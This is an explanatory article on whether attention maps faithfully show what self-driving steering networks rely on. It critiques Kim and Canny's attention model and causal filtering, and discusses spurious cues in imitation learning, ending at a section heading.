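# Attention maps, causal filtering and object-level attention: finding what an image model relies on

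## Attention maps and the question of what a network relies on

An attention map shows the weights that a neural network assigns to the parts of an image while it computes an output. In some image networks, a layer assigns each part one number, the attention weight, and multiplies that part's features by it before any later layer uses them. Drawn over the image as a heat map, these weights show which parts the layer weighted heavily and which it reduced almost to zero. Researchers have offered such maps as explanations since about 2015, first for networks that write captions and soon afterwards for networks that steer cars. The maps take little extra computation, since the network computes the weights anyway, and they are easy to read. It is harder to establish how well they explain the output, because that requires an experiment on the network.

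Suppose a network receives frames from a camera behind a car's windscreen and outputs a steering angle. On a bend, its attention map has two bright patches, one on a roadside tree and the other on the painted lane line. The map alone can't show which of them affected the steering angle. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a network of this kind and describe attention falling on trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly occur. Their explanation is that the attention layer has to let through everything that might matter, and only the later layers distinguish the signs from the shrubs. If that is right, a bright patch marks something that might affect the steering, and some of what is marked has no effect.

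### From an image to attention weights

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small filters across it, layer after layer. Partway through, the image has become a much coarser grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called its feature vector, that records how strongly each filter responded in that part of the image. The captioning network in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) turned a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 numbers in each, which gives 196 locations spaced 16 pixels apart.

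Soft attention starts from this grid. A small network gives each cell *i* a score eᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e₁₉₆))

The weights are all positive and sum to one, so when one cell's weight rises, the combined weight of the others must fall. The layer then multiplies each cell's feature vector by its weight. In the captioning network, it also adds up the 196 products to get a single vector of 512 numbers. This vector blends features from the whole image, with highly weighted cells contributing the most. The scores depend on both the picture and the words the network has already produced, so the map changes with each word of the caption.

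Xu and colleagues credit soft attention to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who introduced it in 2014 for machine translation. Xu and colleagues applied it to locations in a picture. They also trained a "hard" version that picks one location at random, with the weights as probabilities. The soft version's practical advantage is that backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, works on it directly.

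Xu and colleagues describe a soft weight as the relative importance given to a location in blending the feature vectors. That is accurate, but readers can easily take importance in the blend to mean importance for the output.

Drawing the map also adds some distortion. Xu and colleagues enlarged the 14 by 14 weights sixteenfold and smoothed them with a Gaussian blur, which accounts for much of the soft glow in their pictures. They also point out that neighbouring cells draw on heavily overlapping areas of the image. A bright patch on the tree may therefore represent a feature vector computed partly from the lane line beside it.

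### Weight and effect

A toy case shows how a part with little attention can matter more than a part with a lot. Let a network have just two image parts, the tree (x₁) and the lane line (x₂), and let its steering output be

output = 0.1·a₁·x₁ + 5·a₂·x₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the attention weights, and 0.1 and 5 stand for what the later layers do with each part's features. Suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1, a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.1. Softmax produces these weights when the tree's score exceeds the lane line's by about 2.2. The tree then contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the lane line contributes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The lane line supplies about 85% of the output of 0.59, even though the tree has nine times the attention.

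*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes the same point about transformers, the family of networks behind modern language models. The weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so the paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α·f(x)‖, where f(x) is the part's features after the layer has transformed them. This measure gives exactly 0.09 and 0.5 in the toy case, but it is only a partial fix in a real network, because later layers can amplify a short vector or discard a long one.

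The direct way to find out what a part does is to change it. An intervention changes one part of the input, or of the network's internal state, and holds the rest fixed. Its effect is the resulting change in output, which depends on what is held fixed. If the tree is deleted but a₂ stays at 0.1, the output falls slightly. If the softmax is run again without the tree, the lane line gets all the attention and a₂ rises to 1.

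| Part removed | Attention weight | Output with the other weight held fixed | Output with the weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Tree | 0.9 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Lane line | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lane line has the larger effect with the weights fixed (0.50, against 0.09 for the tree). When the weights are recomputed, the tree has the larger effect (4.41, against 0.49 for the lane line), because its presence had been holding the lane line's weight down. Both results are correct, but for different interventions, so anyone who reports an effect has to specify which intervention they made.

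A saliency map is any picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter for an output, regardless of how it was computed. An attention map is one kind. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes an early example of another kind, by Zeiler and Fergus, which plots measured effects. They slid a small grey square across a photograph, ran an image classifier at every position and plotted how far the score for the correct class dropped. At most positions the square usually changed the score little, but when it covered the dog's face, the classifier no longer labelled the picture "Pomeranian". This kind of map shows measured effects directly, but it takes hundreds of runs per image, and Bau notes that the grey square is an arbitrary choice.

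### Faithful and merely plausible

Xu and colleagues reported that their maps matched human intuition very strongly. This supports the maps, but less than it seems to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human, and faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually determined the output. For example, a steering map that highlights a lane line would probably convince a driver even if the lane line had no effect on the network's steering.

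Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could judge that would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation. They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. They describe testing this claim by erasing the highest-ranked parts to see whether the decision changes, or the lowest-ranked parts to see whether it stays the same. They hold attention to this standard too. Attention weights are more directly tied to the network's computation than most explanations are, since the network multiplies by them, but the claim that they are "inherently interpretable" still has to be tested, and by 2020 several papers on language networks had already cast doubt on it.

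Reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg record this assumption without endorsing it. Softmax breaks it by construction, as the last column of the toy case's table shows. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which network and on which inputs. This seems the right approach to attention maps, because a single counterexample shows that weights and effects can diverge, but not how often they do.

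### Spurious attention and spurious cues

Two faults go by similar names in this literature. Spurious attention is attention on a region whose removal does not change the output. If the tree's multiplier in the toy case were 0 instead of 0.1, the 0.9 on the tree would be entirely spurious. Spurious attention makes the map a faulty explanation, even though the steering may still be good.

A spurious cue is an input that changes the network's output but is a bad reason to act. In this case the attention map may be accurate, and the driving needs fixing. Spurious cues come mostly from the way engineers train driving networks. In imitation learning, they record camera frames along with a human driver's use of the wheel and pedals, then train a network to reproduce the driver's action from the frame. ALVINN, at the end of the 1980s, was the first neural network to map road images directly to steering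 in this way. The simplest form of imitation learning, called behavioural cloning, treats each frame as a question and the driver's action as the answer. It favours any feature that predicts the driver's action, regardless of why it does.

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but network A sees the road and the dashboard, while network B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light strongly predicts that the driver is braking in the same frame, and network A learns to brake only when the light is on. Both networks do well in training. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians and A does not, because the light stays off until something else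 applies the brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explicitly identifies the hidden cause as the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake and so turns on the light.

Switching the lamp on and off in front of the human driver does not change the driver's braking, so the lamp is not a cause of expert braking. But network A's output flips when the lamp is switched on and off in its input picture. Because the lamp has a large effect on the network, a test that removed regions one at a time would rightly keep it on the map. Such a test can detect spurious attention, but recognising the lamp as a spurious cue also requires knowing something about driving or watching the car drive.

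Testing on held-out recordings does not help, because the correlation holds there too. De Haan and colleagues took simple control tasks and Atari games, including Pong, and added the player's previous action to the network's input (in the games, as a small digit printed on the screen). Networks with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded moves better than networks trained on the plain screen, but played worse.

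De Haan and colleagues also reprint a driving result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in a realistic video game with and without the car's past path as an input. The network given the past path had lower prediction error on recordings (a perplexity of 0.834, versus 0.989 without it), but it had a shorter driving distance (145 versus 269) and more collisions on average (6.5 versus 3.4). The collision counts varied a great deal, so the Pong result is clearer evidence, since the experimenters added the cue themselves.

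As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its input variables, then let it act with different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the two simplest tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. They did not test the method on realistic driving, and trial runs would be harder to do on a public road. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a cruder remedy used in the driving system ChauffeurNet, which randomly drops the car's past motion during training. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, this kind of dropout helped on some tasks but did worse than their own method.

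Real driving data contain cues of this kind without anyone planting them. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in which a network learns to stay stopped because stationary cars in the recordings nearly always remain stationary in the next moment. A more recent concern is that planners rely on the car's own speed and motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner that uses only these can match the best published scores on nuScenes, a common benchmark that compares planned paths with recorded ones. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), Tang, Feng and colleagues set the speed input of a planner called VAD to zero, and its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. The distance for their own redesigned planner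 rose less, from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, but that planner still relied heavily on speed.

The size of that effect does not by itself make speed a spurious cue, because a car's position in three seconds depends on how fast it is going, and a planner should be expected to respond to a false reading of zero. The stronger evidence that the planner relies too much on speed is that about three quarters of the benchmark's driving is straight ahead, and that Tang and colleagues found VAD's errors clearly larger on turns. An attention map over the camera image would show none of this, because the speed reading is not in the image.

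In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) still count such shortcuts as an open problem, including for driving networks that reason in words. They masked objects in videos of the moments before an accident and recorded how often people and models changed their decision to stop, slow down or keep going. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was masked. One fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in about 46% of cases whether the masks covered that object or covered irrelevant objects or bare background. Most of the other models behaved similarly. Because masking almost anything can change these models' decisions, a change alone is poor evidence that a model had identified the hazard. Many of the changes may be reactions to the mask itself or the result of unstable decisions.

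## Training a steering network with an attention map

Kim and Canny built their steering network by adding attention to an older one. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network at NVIDIA to steer from one front-facing camera. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output draws on every input. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road onto another. Kim and Canny kept the convolutional layers and replaced the rest with attention and a memory of earlier frames. They also added a second stage that masks parts of the finished attention map to find which ones affect the steering.

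### The input and the target

They shrank each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels and left out frames where the car was moving slower than 1 metre per second. For each remaining frame, the network predicts the inverse turning radius, u = 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car is following.

Bojarski and colleagues chose 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius, as the target for two reasons. First, a given steering-wheel angle turns different cars by different amounts, so a network trained on angles is tied to the car that recorded them, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) also points out. Second, the radius is infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. Kim and Canny mistakenly attribute this numerical problem to the steering angle, which is close to zero on a straight road.

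To get back to a steering-wheel angle θ, they use an approximation:

θ = u · d · K · (1 + S·v²)

Here d is the distance between the axles, K is the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn), v is the speed and S corrects for the tyres slipping. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, u is 0.005. At low speed, the driver of a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering ratio of 15 holds the steering wheel at about 12 degrees on this bend.

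Drivers fidget with the wheel and sensors add noise, so Kim and Canny smoothed the recorded angles and speeds. Each smoothed value is 5% the new reading and 95% the previous smoothed value, which at 20 frames per second delays the signal by about a second on average. They chose 5% because it gave the lowest error on test recordings from Comma.ai, one of their datasets. They should have chosen it on separate data, although the differences between settings were small.

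### From the frame to a steering command

The first three convolutional layers move 5 by 5 filters in steps of two, so each halves the resolution. The last two move 3 by 3 filters in steps of one. Kim and Canny left out max pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. The output is a 10 by 20 grid of 200 locations, spaced 8 pixels apart, with 64 numbers at each.

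Based on the filter sizes, each cell's feature vector can draw on an area of 61 by 61 pixels, which spans more than three quarters of the frame's height. On the attention map, the same cell represents a patch only 8 pixels wide. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the areas seen by neighbouring cells overlap in their captioning network. Here that overlap is very large, so a bright patch shows only roughly where the information is.

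The rest of the network runs once per frame. It includes an LSTM, a type of layer that carries a memory, the hidden state h, from one frame to the next. At frame t:

1. A small network scores each location from its feature vector xₜ,ᵢ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. Softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights aₜ,ᵢ.
2. The layer multiplies each feature vector by its weight and joins the 200 results end to end into one list of 12,800 numbers.
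3. It multiplies the whole list by a single number βₜ between 0 and 1, also computed from hₜ₋₁. The result is yₜ.
4. The LSTM updates its hidden state to hₜ, and a final layer computes the inverse turning radius from yₜ and hₜ.

The map leaves out two influences on the network's output. The first is βₜ, the number that scales each frame's features. It comes from Xu and colleagues, who noticed that including it made their attention weights favour objects. The weights sum to one whatever βₜ is, so a frame whose features the network scales down almost to zero gets a map as bright as any other. The second is the LSTM's first hidden state in each sequence, which the network computes from a plain average of all 200 feature vectors. Some information from the whole picture therefore reaches the output without passing through the attention weights.

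Kim and Canny trained on sequences of 20 consecutive frames, about one second of driving. They tried one to five LSTM layers and used one, since adding more brought no significant improvement. They had first trained the convolutional layers as part of a plain steering network without attention, and then fed the resulting feature grids to the attention part. The attention layer therefore received features that were already good enough for steering, which makes it less surprising that adding attention did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

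### Flattening instead of summing

Joining the weighted vectors end to end, or flattening them, is unusual. Most soft attention, including that of Xu and colleagues, adds them up. In the resulting 64 numbers, a strong response to a painted line looks much the same whether the line is to the left or the right of the car, unless the features themselves encode position. Steering requires that information, although captioning often doesn't.

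In the conference version of their paper, Kim and Canny argue for flattening because averaging is prone to remove spatial information. In their March 2017 preprint, they claimed more strongly that flattening significantly improved accuracy, and referred readers to a later section for the comparison. That section compares networks with and without attention but includes no summed version. The conference version omits the accuracy claim. The spatial argument is sensible, but Kim and Canny don't report a measurement of how much flattening helped.

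Flattening has a cost for the map. Suppose that the next layer is linear and look at one of its outputs. With summing, that layer has one set of multipliers w for all locations:

w·(a₁x₁ + … + a₂₀₀x₂₀₀) = a₁(w·x₁) + … + a₂₀₀(w·x₂₀₀)

With flattening, each location has its own set:

w₁·(a₁x₁) + … + w₂₀₀·(a₂₀₀x₂₀₀) = a₁(w₁·x₁) + … + a₂₀₀(w₂₀₀·x₂₀₀)

If two cells have identical features and one has four times the attention, then with summing it contributes four times as much to this output. Flattening doesn't guarantee this. If the attention weights are 0.02 and 0.005, but the layer's multipliers for the second cell are ten times as large, the second cell contributes two and a half times as much as the first. The toy network with the tree and the lane line was an extreme case of this. Even with summing, more attention doesn't guarantee a larger contribution, because the cells' features differ,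 but summing does treat all locations alike.

The multipliers are fixed once training ends, while the attention weights change with every frame. Later layers can therefore cancel a constant imbalance between two locations, but they can't cancel changes in the weights from frame to frame. So a change in one location's attention over time seems to be better evidence than a comparison of two locations within one frame, which is the comparison people make when they look at a heat map.

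A year later, in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the same group built a network that predicts acceleration and change of course and explains them in sentences (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018). Its controller goes back to the usual method of summing the weighted vectors. The group also changed several other things, including the inputs and outputs, so the results don't show which of the two designs steers better.

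### A penalty that is constant as printed

Kim and Canny wanted the attention to cover more of the image, so they added a penalty to the training loss. Over a sequence of T = 20 frames, the loss they print is

Σₜ |uₜ − ûₜ| + λ · Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ aₜ,ᵢ)

where ûₜ is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is the total attention that location i receives over the sequence. The trouble is that the weights sum to one in every frame, so the totals over all 200 locations always sum to 20. The penalty is then λ·(200 − 20) = 180λ whatever the network does, and adding a constant to a loss has no influence on training.

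Xu and colleagues, from whom the idea comes, square the bracket. That changes everything, as three ways of distributing attention over 20 frames show:

| Attention over the 20 frames | Penalty as printed | Penalty with the bracket squared |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 200 locations in every frame | 180λ | 162λ |
| All on one location, a new one in each frame | 180λ | 180λ |
| All on the same location throughout | 180λ | 560λ |

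The conference version prints the same formula, also without the square. The square would be easy to lose in typesetting, but the conference version was a natural place to restore it.

Both versions show attention maps for λ = 0, 10 and 20, and Kim and Canny report that attention spreads more widely as λ grows. If their code followed the printed formula, this trend can only be chance variation between training runs, such as from different random starting weights. The code probably differed from the formula, since the maps changed in the intended direction.

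A missing square doesn't fully explain the maps, though. The inverse turning radius, u, is very small. For the car described above, a steering-wheel error of 2.5 degrees is an error of about 0.001 in u, which adds up to 0.02 over 20 frames. With λ = 10, the squared penalty would be at least 1,620. It would far outweigh the steering error and force the attention to be almost perfectly even, unless the code also scaled one of the two terms. The paper therefore doesn't give enough detail to reconstruct the loss behind the reported effect of λ, and it illustrates that effect with a single sequence of eight frames.

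Kim and colleagues replaced this penalty in 2018 with one that has the opposite effect. The new penalty is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is zero when one location has all the attention and highest when all locations have the same amount. Penalising entropy makes maps sparser and easier to read, but it also reduced accuracy. As the penalty's coefficient rose from 0 to 100, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s², and at 1,000 it reached 5.02. The error in course was 6.06 degrees at 0, 6.17 at 100 and 6.94 at 1,000. They call the loss of performance slight, which is fair up to 100 but not at 1,000, where the acceleration error was more than double its original value.

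### Accuracy on recorded driving

Kim and Canny trained and tested their network on about 1.25 million frames, or 16 hours of driving in California. Comma.ai supplied about seven hours on highways and city streets, by day and night. Udacity supplied about eight hours of daytime urban driving, and a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE) supplied one hour of daytime highway driving. The table gives the average absolute error in degrees on the test recordings, with the standard deviation in brackets.

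| Network | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 2.54 (3.19) | 1.27 (1.57) | 4.12 (4.83) |
| With LSTM, no attention | 2.58 (3.44) | 1.57 (2.27) | 4.15 (4.93) |
| With attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 (3.25) | 1.18 (1.66) | 4.15 (4.93) |
| With attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 (3.51) | 1.25 (1.79) | 4.17 (4.96) |
| With attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 (3.20) | 1.20 (1.66) | 4.19 (4.93) |

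They conclude that attention does not degrade control accuracy, which looks right on these recordings. The plain network is slightly worse than all the attention networks on HCE, slightly better than all of them on Udacity, and in the middle on Comma.ai. The network in the second row is the fairer comparison because it also has an LSTM, and the attention networks do about as well as it or better.

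These results don't show that attention improves the network. The table has one training run per row, so it doesn't measure how much the errors would vary between repeated runs of the same network. The three attention rows have no steady trend with λ, and if the penalty really was constant, they are three repeats of the same training and give a rough idea of that variation. Their errors on Comma.ai differ by up to 0.12 degrees, more than the gap between any of them and the plain network.

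The standard deviations are larger than the averages in every cell. They measure how much the errors vary, not the uncertainty in the averages. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation of their sizes would be about three quarters of the average size. Here the ratio is around 1.2 to 1.4, so most frames must have small errors and a minority very large ones. Udacity is the hardest of the three because, as Kim and Canny explain, it has many turns at intersections on residential roads. The network isn't given the route, so it often can't know which turn the driver is about to take.

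All the networks being compared also overfitted heavily. The plain network's error on Comma.ai was 0.42 degrees on its training recordings and 2.54 degrees in testing, and the attention networks showed a similar gap.

Kim and colleagues later retested the 2017 design on urban driving, after changing its outputs to acceleration and course. It did slightly better than the plain network on acceleration (6.87 against 6.92 m/s²) and clearly better on course (10.2 against 12.1 degrees). This time they didn't test an LSTM network without attention, so the improvement may come from the LSTM's memory rather than from attention. The improvement also doesn't extend to every driving network, since Kim and Bansal later found that plain attention lowered accuracy in theirs.

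### From recorded frames to driving

All these errors are measured offline. The network receives a frame from a human's drive and outputs a steering command, but the next frame comes from the same drive whatever the command was, so the network's mistakes never affect its later inputs.

How much that matters depends on whether the errors stay in one direction, which the average absolute error doesn't measure. Suppose the car described above runs along a straight road with its steering wheel 2.5 degrees off to the right, about the average error on Comma.ai. After 60 metres it is nearly two metres to the right of where it should be. If the error is the same size but keeps switching between right and left, the car stays close to its intended path.

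In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues measured how well offline error predicts driving. They trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, checked each at several points in training, and had them drive to destinations in a town they had not seen. Among the half with the lowest offline error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. For absolute error, the measure Kim and Canny report, it was 0.61. That correlation is real but far too weak to support conclusions about driving from a difference of a tenth of a degree.

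Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar offline error. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second network's recorded predictions contained a large, brief error in a turn, which barely changed its average error. The errors in the table above are spread unevenly enough that their average could hide a similar mistake. Adding up errors over several consecutive frames did not predict driving any better, even though it should catch a steady drift to one side.

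The link may be weaker still in harder traffic. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 variants of a more modern driving network on longer CARLA routes, using a score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The two offline measures that had done best for Codevilla and colleagues, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. Only the first drop is large, and the figures aren't strictly comparable because Codevilla and colleagues used trip completion instead. One reason Aich and colleagues give for the weak link is that recordings consist almost entirely of uneventful driving, so an average barely reflects the rare moments when a mistake is dangerous.

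Bojarski and colleagues warn that a network trained only on a human driver's own path will slowly drift off the road, because it never learns to recover from mistakes. They added images from two side cameras, shifted and rotated as if the car had strayed, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. Kim and Canny trained without such images because the Comma.ai and HCE recordings have only a front camera. Their attention network could therefore match the plain one's accuracy on every recording and still fail to stay in its lane, as could a plain network trained the same way.

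## Filtering the map by masking one region at a time

The second stage of Kim and Canny's method, causal filtering, tests the trained network's attention map without changing the network. A program groups the bright parts of the map into blobs, masks one blob at a time, runs the network again and keeps only the blobs whose masking made a difference to the output. On two of their three datasets, this discarded about three in five blobs.

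### Why the network attends to trees

Kim and Canny explain the attention on trees by the need to pass on anything that might be a road sign, which is plausible given how the network learns. The later layers can ignore a bush that the attention layer lets through, but they can't recover a sign that it blocks. Blocking a sign therefore reduces accuracy in training much more than letting a bush through, so training favours an attention layer that passes on every candidate. The bush does take some weight away from the lane line, because the weights sum to one, but the later layers can partly make up for that with larger multipliers on the lane line's features.

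They compare this to a driver who notices something at the edge of vision and then looks straight at it to identify it. The first half of the comparison fits the finding in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) that a driver can detect a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb with peripheral vision without being able to identify them. But the network has no equivalent of the second look. It computes all 200 feature vectors at the same resolution before assigning any weights, and the later layers get weighted copies of those vectors with no new detail.

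Road signs are also a slightly odd example for this network, which predicts only how sharply the car turns. Many signs affect speed instead, and a stop sign on a straight road doesn't change the steering. The explanation suits the group's 2018 network better, since that one also predicts acceleration. In the 2018 paper, human judges rated 62.4% of the written explanations correct when the text generator reused the controller's attention, and 64.0% when it had no link to that attention. Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to this result, suggesting that the controller may attend to places where there could be a stop sign and that this may confuse the text generator. But the gap is only four clips out of 250, so it could easily be chance. Neither paper tests the idea directly, for example by training a network on roads without signs and checking whether it stops attending to trees.

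### From a bright map to separate blobs

This example applies the procedure to one frame, using invented numbers. A car is on a left-hand bend. The human driver holds the steering wheel at 10 degrees to the left, and the network predicts 8 degrees. The attention map is bright in five places: the lane line, a tree, the car ahead, a guardrail and a shadow across the road.

1. Take the 10 by 20 grid of attention weights for each of several consecutive frames. Enlarge each grid eightfold, to the 80 by 160 pixels of the input, and smooth it with a Gaussian blur. The example frame now has five soft bright patches on a dim background.
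2. Scatter 500 points, which Kim and Canny call particles, over the map at random. Each pixel's chance of receiving a particle is proportional to its attention, and a pixel can receive more than one. In the example, 170 particles land on the lane line, 120 on the tree, 95 on the car, 60 on the guardrail, 35 on the shadow and 20 elsewhere.
3. Give each particle its frame number as a third coordinate and pool the particles from all the frames. A lane line that stays in view then forms one long cloud through time.
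4. Group the particles with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. The five patches become five clusters, and the algorithm discards the 20 stray particles.
5. For each cluster in each frame, draw the convex hull, which is the outline that a rubber band would make around the particles.
6. Set every pixel inside one hull to zero, run the network on the altered frame and record the steering. Restore the frame and repeat this for the next hull.
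7. Compare each result with the unmasked one, and delete from the map the blobs whose masking had no effect.

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm from 1996, finds areas where particles are crowded together. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum count. A particle is a core point if at least that many particles, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, which also includes any other particle within the radius of one of its core points. The remaining particles are noise. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, which suits driving, where the number of bright patches changes from frame to frame.

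The random scatter in step 2 packs particles more densely where the map is brighter, and DBSCAN can detect that density. It also makes the blobs vary a little between runs. A patch with 7% of the attention, like the shadow, gets 35 particles on average, but anything from about 24 to 46 is normal. If the minimum count is high, a faint patch may form a cluster in one run and be treated as noise in the next.

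Kim and Canny leave out several details needed to code the procedure. Neither the preprint nor the conference version gives the width of the blur, the two DBSCAN settings, or the number of pixels of distance that one frame of time should count as. It is also unclear whether the 500 particles are for each frame or for the whole sequence. Spread over 20 frames, 500 particles would leave 25 per frame, and the shadow would get fewer than two. A hull needs at least three particles to have any area, so 500 per frame is the more workable reading.

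These choices can change which blobs the filter keeps. If the radius is large enough to join the tree to the lane line, the two pass the test together and the tree stays on the map. The convex hull can have a similar effect, because on a bend the curved lane line's hull also covers the road inside the curve and perhaps part of the car ahead.

### The result of masking each blob

The table continues the invented example. Steering is in degrees to the left, and the error is the absolute difference from the human driver's 10 degrees.

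| Masked blob | Particles | Steering | Change in output | Error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| Lane line | 170 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Tree | 120 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Car ahead | 95 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Guardrail | 60 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Shadow | 35 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose we count a region as having an effect if masking it changes the output by at least 0.5 degrees. The filter then keeps the lane line, the car and the shadow and removes the tree and the guardrail, so 40% of the blobs are spurious. The tree had more than three times as much attention as the shadow, but masking it changed the output only a fifteenth as much.

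On real recordings, Kim and Canny found that 62% of all attention blobs were spurious for Comma.ai and 58% for HCE. They also show filtered maps for Udacity but give no percentage. If the two figures are right, someone who picks a bright blob at random from a Comma.ai or HCE map and assumes it affected the steering will be wrong more often than not.

The figures count blobs, which differ in size. Kim and colleagues later restated the result as a reduction of about 60% in "hot" attention pixels, which is a different quantity. If the spurious blobs are mostly small, removing 60% of them clears much less than 60% of the bright area. In the example, the lane line is one of five blobs but has more than a third of the clustered particles.

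### Zeroed weights or zeroed pixels

Kim and Canny describe the mask in two conflicting ways. In their introduction, they set a blob's attention weights to zero, but in the method section, they set the pixels inside its hull to zero, as in step 6 above. These two interventions can produce different results for the same blob.

Zeroing the weights removes the features of the masked cells but leaves the other cells unchanged, and those may still carry information about the masked region. Each feature vector draws on an area of 61 by 61 pixels, so a pixel near the middle of the frame contributes to between 49 and 64 of the 200 cells. A lane line can therefore keep influencing the steering through cells outside its blob, and the test would underestimate its effect.

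Zeroing the pixels removes the lane line from all of these cells. It also disturbs whatever else they encode about that part of the road, and it adds a black patch to the image, which the network may react to. Because the network recomputes its attention weights, weight that was on a masked tree can move to the lane line.

In the toy network, the tree's effect was 0.09 when the lane line kept its old weight and 4.41 when the softmax ran again. Zeroing the tree's attention weights matches the first case, as long as the remaining weights aren't rescaled. Zeroing its pixels roughly matches the second, although a black patch still gets a score and some attention. With a threshold of 0.2, the tree would count as spurious in the first case but would be the most influential region of the picture in the second.

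The published percentages probably come from zeroed pixels. In the discussion section of the conference version, Kim and Canny suggest masking a region's convolutional features as a possible way to save computation. Setting a cell's attention weight to zero already does this, because the layer multiplies the cell's features by the weight. They are unlikely to have proposed it as an alternative if they were already doing it. The sentence about zeroed weights was already in the preprint, and they may have left it in.

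It is also unclear how Kim and Canny handled the network's memory. They describe masking each cluster in each frame, which could mean altering one frame at a time. The LSTM's hidden state would then still hold information about the same lane line from earlier frames, and the steering might barely change. Masking the cluster in every frame where it appears would remove that information too. If they masked single frames and kept the memory from the unmasked ones, the test missed effects that build up over time, and the shares of 62% and 58% are probably too high.

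### Lost accuracy or changed output

The criterion for keeping a blob also varies within the paper. Kim and Canny write in the introduction and the conclusion about an effect on the network's output. In the method section, they measure a decrease in prediction performance, which means that masking the blob has to take the prediction further from what the human driver did. Let u be the driver's inverse turning radius, û the network's normal prediction and û′ its prediction with the blob masked. The two criteria are then

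change in output = |û′ − û|

loss of accuracy = |u − û′| − |u − û|

Masking a blob can't increase the error by more than it changes the output, so every blob that passes the accuracy test also passes the output test at the same threshold. But a blob can pass the output test and fail the accuracy test. If masking a blob moves the steering in the example from 8 degrees to 12, the output changes by 4 degrees, but the error is 2 degrees both before and after, so no accuracy is lost.

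The shadow in the example is a more worrying case. It pulls the network's steering 1.5 degrees away from the driver's, so masking it makes the network more accurate. At a threshold of 0.5 degrees, the accuracy test counts the shadow as spurious, which raises the spurious share from 40% to 60%. The test therefore deletes the blob with the second-largest effect of the five, even though it is one of the regions an engineer looking for spurious cues would most want to see on the map.

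If the method section describes what Kim and Canny actually did, then 62% and 58% are upper limits on the share of blobs that an output test with the same masks and threshold would have found spurious. Only the output test works in a self-driving car, because there is no human steering to compare with. Kim and Canny would therefore need it for the real-time explanations they want to show passengers.

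### How large an effect has to be

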